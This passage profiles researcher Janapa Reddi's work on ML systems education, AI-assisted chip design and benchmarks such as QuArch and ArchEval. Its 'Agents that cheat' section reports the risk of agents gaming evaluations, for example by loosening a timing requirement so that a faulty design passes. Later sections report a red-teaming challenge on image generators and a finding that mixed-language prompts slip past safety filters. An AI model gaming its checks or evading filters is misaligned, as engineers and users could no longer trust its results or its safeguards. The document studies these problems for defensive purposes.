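The study shows how much carbon TinyML would have to save, but doesn't show that it saves that much. Prakash and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared the devices with doing nothing, rather than with other ways of cutting emissions. They also warned that people may buy more devices as they become cheaper and more efficient, and that saving carbon doesn't solve other problems, such as electronic waste and the effects of lithium mining.

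### From course notes to a textbook

The textbook, *Machine Learning Systems*, began with CS249r, a graduate seminar on TinyML that Janapa Reddi started at Harvard in 2020. The seminar had no textbook, so its course notes became one. The book was openly released on GitHub in 2022 according to the project, or in September 2023 according to an independent software directory. Students and teachers elsewhere corrected and extended it. By 2024 it had grown beyond TinyML to cover training on large clusters, and it moved to its own website, mlsysbook.ai.

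MIT Press plans to publish it in two volumes, which Janapa Reddi expects in 2026 and 2027. The online edition will remain free. The first volume, *Introduction to Machine Learning Systems*, has 976 pages, and the bookseller Schweitzer listed it for about November 24, 2026. The printed book's release is unconfirmed.

Janapa Reddi says more than 50 universities on five continents teach from the material, and that it has over 95 contributors and 22,800 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. He hopes to reach a million learners by 2030. According to the project's history, the book passed 10,000 stars in 2023, but Machine Learning Systems' *From the Author's Desk*, an index of its newsletters, shows that the community celebrated that milestone in December 2025.

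The September 2024 edition of *Machine Learning Systems* states that its contributors may have used "various editing tools, including generative AI technology", and that Janapa Reddi, as main author and editor, oversaw the content. It warns that errors may remain and asks readers to report them. It doesn't identify which passages involved AI or how much of the text AI wrote, so readers can't check those passages more carefully.

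### The case for AI engineering

Janapa Reddi argues that building AI systems should be its own discipline, alongside software engineering and computer engineering. He calls it AI engineering and defines it as building efficient, reliable, safe and robust intelligent systems that work in the real world. In a January 2026 newsletter, *The Shift Toward AI Engineering*, he traced the idea to his own career, in which he kept meeting the same constraints while working on hardware, software and machine learning.

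He made the argument in more detail in March, in *The Model Is Not the Product*. Citing a 2015 paper by Google engineers, he wrote that the model makes up about 5% of the code in a working machine learning system. The rest handles tasks such as preparing data, serving answers and monitoring. He wrote that universities teach students to build the 5% and leave them to learn the rest at work.

He also argued that data, algorithms and machines constrain one another, so engineers have to understand all three. His main example was the Chinese company DeepSeek. US export controls limited it to Nvidia chips with 56% slower connections between them, so it designed a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the data the chips have to exchange. Another example was Meta, which recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on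 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours.

These examples show that AI developers need to understand hardware, but not that they need a separate discipline. Janapa Reddi learned the necessary skills through existing fields, and DeepSeek's engineers managed without a degree in AI engineering. He also says that the 5% share hasn't changed since 2015, but gives no newer measurement. His complaint about teaching is stronger, since many courses do separate algorithms from systems. But there are exceptions, including a Carnegie Mellon course he cites, which covers both programming AI chips and training across many machines.

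### TinyTorch and MLSys·im

His own answer to the teaching problem includes TinyTorch, a set of 20 programming modules in which students build a small version of PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, on a laptop with 4 GB of memory. *TinyTorch* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes an exercise on Adam, a common method for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

The simplest method stores two numbers for each parameter: its current value and its gradient, which shows how changing it would affect the model's error. Adam also stores a running average of past gradients, *m*, and one of their squares, *v*. For each new gradient *g*, the students' code calculates:

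m = 0.9m + 0.1g

v = 0.999v + 0.001g²

It then changes the parameter in proportion to m/√v. The first average smooths out erratic gradients, and dividing by √v keeps parameters with large gradients from changing too much.

By writing this code, students see that Adam needs four stored numbers for each parameter, while the simple method needs two. They then apply this to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At 4 bytes per number, the simple method would need 1.4 terabytes and Adam 2.8, not counting the results of each layer. Janapa Reddi hasn't yet tested whether students learn more this way than in an ordinary course.

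MLSys·im, which he described in *MLSYS·IM* (2026), lets students make similar estimates for hardware they can't afford. It uses simple equations to find which of 22 limits, such as memory, network speed or cost, will hold a system back. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it won't fit on a single 80 GB chip.

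## What does he work on now, and how far does it concern AI safety?

Janapa Reddi now works largely on using AI agents to help design computers. A smaller part of his research concerns AI safety, mainly the harmful output of image generators and the safety of robots and sensors. His design work also touches on a safety problem, because AI agents can cheat on the tests engineers use to judge them.

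### Posts, students and honors

According to his CV, he returned to Harvard in 2019 as the John L. Loeb Associate Professor of Engineering and Applied Sciences and became Gordon McKay Professor in 2025. He heads the university's Edge Computing Lab. In May 2026 he had 12 doctoral students, and 10 others had graduated.

Jingwen Leng, who studied graphics processors with him in Texas, is now a full professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to Harvard University's *Team* page. Brian Plancher became an assistant professor at Barnard College, and Colby Banbury joined Microsoft Research. Other graduates went to Apple and Nvidia, and Yu-Shun Hsiao founded a robotics start-up.

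Janapa Reddi held five visiting posts in industry between 2017 and 2025. Besides his time with Google's chip and TensorFlow groups, he worked with Facebook's augmented-reality chip team in 2019, Google DeepMind in 2022–2023 and Google Research in 2024–2025. He also planned to become a visiting professor at ETH Zürich in July 2026. Whether he did is unconfirmed, and he mentions only Harvard in *About the Author*, a note dated July 6, 2026. His OECD profile lists him in the organization's expert group on AI compute, efficiency and resilience.

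Most of his research honors since 2019 are for papers. In 2020 he shared the best research paper award at the Design Automation Conference. The award must have been for his only paper there that year, which was about a number format designed for deep learning. *IEEE Micro* magazine included his work in its annual Top Picks in 2021, 2025 and 2026. He was also the last author of a 2024 paper in *Nature* on a bendable microprocessor made without silicon.

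### Architecture 2.0

Janapa Reddi and Amir Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind use the name "Architecture 2.0" for computer design in which AI agents do part of the work. These agents can run tools, such as a simulator, as well as write text. The two published their first paper on the idea in 2023 and a longer article in 2025. Janapa Reddi is now writing an online book about it, also called *Architecture 2.0*.

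The agent searches among possible designs. For a memory cache, for example, an architect chooses its size, the number of places where it can store a given piece of data, and the rule for discarding data when it is full. With eight sizes, five arrangements and six rules, there are 240 possible caches. A chip with two such caches has 57,600 combinations, not counting any choices about the processor itself. A single simulation can take hours or months, so nobody can try them all.

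In *The Moonshot for Architecture 2.0* (2026), the book's first chapter, Janapa Reddi describes how an agent could help. One AI method proposes designs, and a fast approximate model estimates how well each would work. A slower, more accurate simulator tests the promising ones. Another method looks for invalid assumptions, and a human architect decides whether the evidence is good enough.

His long-term goal is a system that could take a one-sentence request for a mobile augmented and virtual reality processor limited to 3 watts, and return a report on the possible designs, including the evidence for its choices and the alternatives it rejected. He doesn't claim that current AI can do this reliably. In *Week 14*, the last post for a course on the subject, he asked whether AI agents could become co-designers of computer systems and answered "yes—and also no".

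A major obstacle is missing data. AI models learned to program partly from the vast amount of code on the internet, but companies rarely publish the details of their chips. Janapa Reddi and Tschand argued in *Week 7*, an earlier post for the course, that engineers also leave much of their reasoning unwritten. In *Data, Representations, and Architecture World Models*, another chapter of the book, Janapa Reddi gives examples such as an engineer's sense that a simulator's result can't be trusted, or the memory of why a team left out a particular test. Published papers normally describe designs that worked, so a model trained on papers learns little about designs that failed.

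### QuArch: what language models know about architecture

*QuArch* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), on which Janapa Reddi is the last author, tested how well language models understand computer architecture. An earlier version probably earned him a 2025 "Best of" award from *IEEE Computer Architecture Letters*, since it was his only paper in the journal that year.

The test has 2,671 questions. Language models drafted 1,547 multiple-choice questions, and three experts reviewed each one. The other 1,124 need written answers and came from university exams, competitions and volunteers.

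The questions cover four skills. On branch prediction, for example, a recall question asks what information a certain part of the predictor stores. An analysis question asks which of two predictors would make a program run faster. A design question asks for a suitable predictor, and an implementation question asks for working code.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, all from 2025. Each model answered every question three times.

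| Model | Recall | Analysis | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.2 | 34.6 | 26.2 | 28.0 |

All the models could recall the facts, but they differed greatly in how well they used them. Some made assumptions that no architect would make, such as numbering memory by the word instead of by the byte. Others failed to track how one part of a system affected the rest.

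Prakash and colleagues attribute much of the difference to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5, which ran without reasoning, by 22 to 33 percentage points on the harder skills but by only 2 on recall. GPT-5.2 is also a newer model, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

The design scores are also less precise than they look. They are consistent with a set of only 42 questions, so each question is worth 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro in design amounts to two or three questions.

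Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the written answers. To check it, 11 experts graded 925 of the answers. Its grades matched theirs on 827, or 89%, close to the 91% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. It wrongly accepted 47 answers and wrongly rejected 51, so its mistakes nearly cancel out in the overall scores.

The team then tested whether the questions could make a model better at design. They trained two open models on answers to 45 of the questions, along with explanations by GPT-5.2. Each model then had to design the memory of a chip for multiplying matrices, within limits on area and energy. It had 20 trials, each with 10 rounds of feedback from a simulator. The smaller model, Gemma 3, succeeded in 14 trials, up from 6 before the training. Llama 3.3 succeeded in 19, up from 11.

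These gains are large for so little training. But they may come as much from GPT-5.2's explanations as from the questions, since the two models were in effect learning from a stronger one.

### ArchEval: agents as architects

A model can answer exam questions well and still design poorly, so *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 design tasks covering processors, memory, AI chips and larger systems. Janapa Reddi is again the last author.

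In one task, the agent writes code for a rule that decides which data a cache should discard. A simulator runs a fixed set of workloads with the new rule and counts how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The score is that number divided by the number for an existing rule. In another task, the score depends on energy use and delay, and the design must stay within an area limit and reach a minimum accuracy.

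The team combines the scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. An agent that scores 1.5 on one task and 0.8 on another has a mean of √(1.5 × 0.8), or about 1.10.

Each agent attempted the tasks with three levels of help:

| What the agent receives | Result |
|---|---|
| A working test setup and repeated feedback from the simulator | All four agents matched or beat the baseline |
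| The simulator's source code, but no test setup | Many agents failed to run useful experiments |
| Data about the workload, but no simulator | Only GPT-5.5 beat the baseline |

Without a simulator, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had a mean score of 1.21 and beat the baseline in 65% of the tasks. But it passed the test of predicting its designs' performance only 15% of the time, so it often produced good designs without accurately predicting how well they would perform. This matters because architects have to reject most ideas before simulating them.

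Wang and colleagues concluded that the agents were "useful optimization assistants rather than autonomous architects". That was a fair description in July 2026, though the results come from a single run of each test, and newer models may do better.

### Agents that cheat

An agent that tries to get the best score may raise it without improving the design. In *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of his book from August, Janapa Reddi warns that agents might exploit quirks in a simulator or flaws in the software that checks their work, or quietly change the design's requirements.

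Suppose every step of a calculation has to finish within 1 nanosecond, and one step takes 1.1. An honest agent would redesign the slow circuit, but an agent with access to the requirements could raise the limit to 1.2 nanoseconds, and the same faulty chip would pass.

Janapa Reddi recommends deciding in advance what an agent may change. If it may change the tests, the evaluators should keep a separate check that it can't alter or bypass. He also recommends red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Human architects remain responsible for the final recommendation. ArchEval already follows some of this advice, since a separate program scores the designs and the team records each agent's steps.

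AI safety researchers call this problem specification gaming or reward hacking, and they study it in many kinds of AI systems. Janapa Reddi's main research comes closest to theirs on this problem, but his purpose is different. He wants reliable evidence that AI improves hardware design. If he succeeds, engineers could also develop more powerful AI chips faster.

### Harmful images

His most direct work on AI safety began with Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmful output from image generators. He and his colleagues announced it in 2023 and published a paper on the results in 2024. His doctoral student Jessica Quaye is the paper's first author, and Lora Aroyo of Google DeepMind is the last.

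Participants typed a prompt and saw images from several models, without knowing which model had made each one. They submitted any harmful images and explained what was wrong with them. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that Quaye and Janapa Reddi co-wrote, reports that 104 people submitted 3,025 pairs of prompts and images.

The challenge was open to anyone online, but an estimated 57% of participants were from North America, and one person supplied much of the data.

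For the follow-up, the researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India. They trained students in AI safety and asked them to draw on local languages and customs. The students looked especially for prompts that seem harmless as text but produce a harmful image, since a text-only filter is likely to miss them. Teachers checked the submissions. The work could be distressing, and about 39% of the students in Punjab used a counselor the project provided.

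The project collected 26,139 pairs from 524 people, more than eight times as many as the first challenge. Stereotypes and bias were the most common harm. Students also reported images that broke religious rules or local laws, which the standard categories of harm didn't cover. Other images were wrong about local culture, such as those showing Western fast food in place of regional dishes.

The totals don't show how often image generators fail, because participants submitted only the failures. They also depend on a broad definition of harm that includes pictures of the wrong dish. This is a real fault in a product for Ghana, but it is much less serious than an image that incites violence.

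The locally recruited students used more languages and covered a wider range of cultural subjects than the original challenge did, but a smaller share of their prompts contained a culturally specific term (58%, compared with 74%).

Rastogi and colleagues also concluded that harmful prompts can get past safety filters by mixing languages. They translated mixed-language prompts fully into English and ran both versions through two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. ShieldGemma missed 39% of the mixed prompts whose English versions it flagged as unsafe. For Perspective API, the figure was 25%.

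The paper's figures make the effect look weaker. The filters also flagged some mixed prompts but not their English translations, almost as often as the reverse. ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the translations, while Perspective API flagged 20.6% and 20.9%. Mixing languages made the filters less consistent but only slightly more lenient. Someone who tried many versions of a prompt could still exploit the inconsistency.

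Janapa Reddi received a 2023 Amazon Research Award for a project called "Benchmarking the Safety of Generative AI Models with Data-centric AI Challenges", according to his Amazon profile. The award probably supported Adversarial Nibbler, since that work is also described as a "data-centric challenge".

### Robots, sensors and AILuminate

His other safety research grew out of his early work on processors that make errors. In 2017 he and Yuhao Zhu published an article whose title called the safety of AI systems a "new horizon for reliability". He has since studied how hardware faults affect drones and how quickly a self-driving car has to process what its cameras see. In 2024 he and his student Jason Jabbour published a paper on the safety of robots and other autonomous machines that use generative AI.

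He has also written about small devices that use AI to watch or listen. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed datasheets for such sensors, like the ones manufacturers provide for electronic parts. A 2025 paper he wrote with Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and others in *Nature Machine Intelligence* discusses the risks that arise as these sensors become common.

MLCommons has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which grades how chatbots respond to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. As a vice president and board member, Janapa Reddi helps run the organization, but he probably didn't help write the papers on AILuminate or its predecessor. His CV lists neither, although it includes other MLCommons papers with dozens of authors.

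In his July 2026 author note, he names safety alongside efficiency, robustness and reliability as qualities that engineers should prove with evidence. No title in his publication list mentions AI alignment, catastrophic risk or government regulation, though he may have discussed them in talks or interviews.
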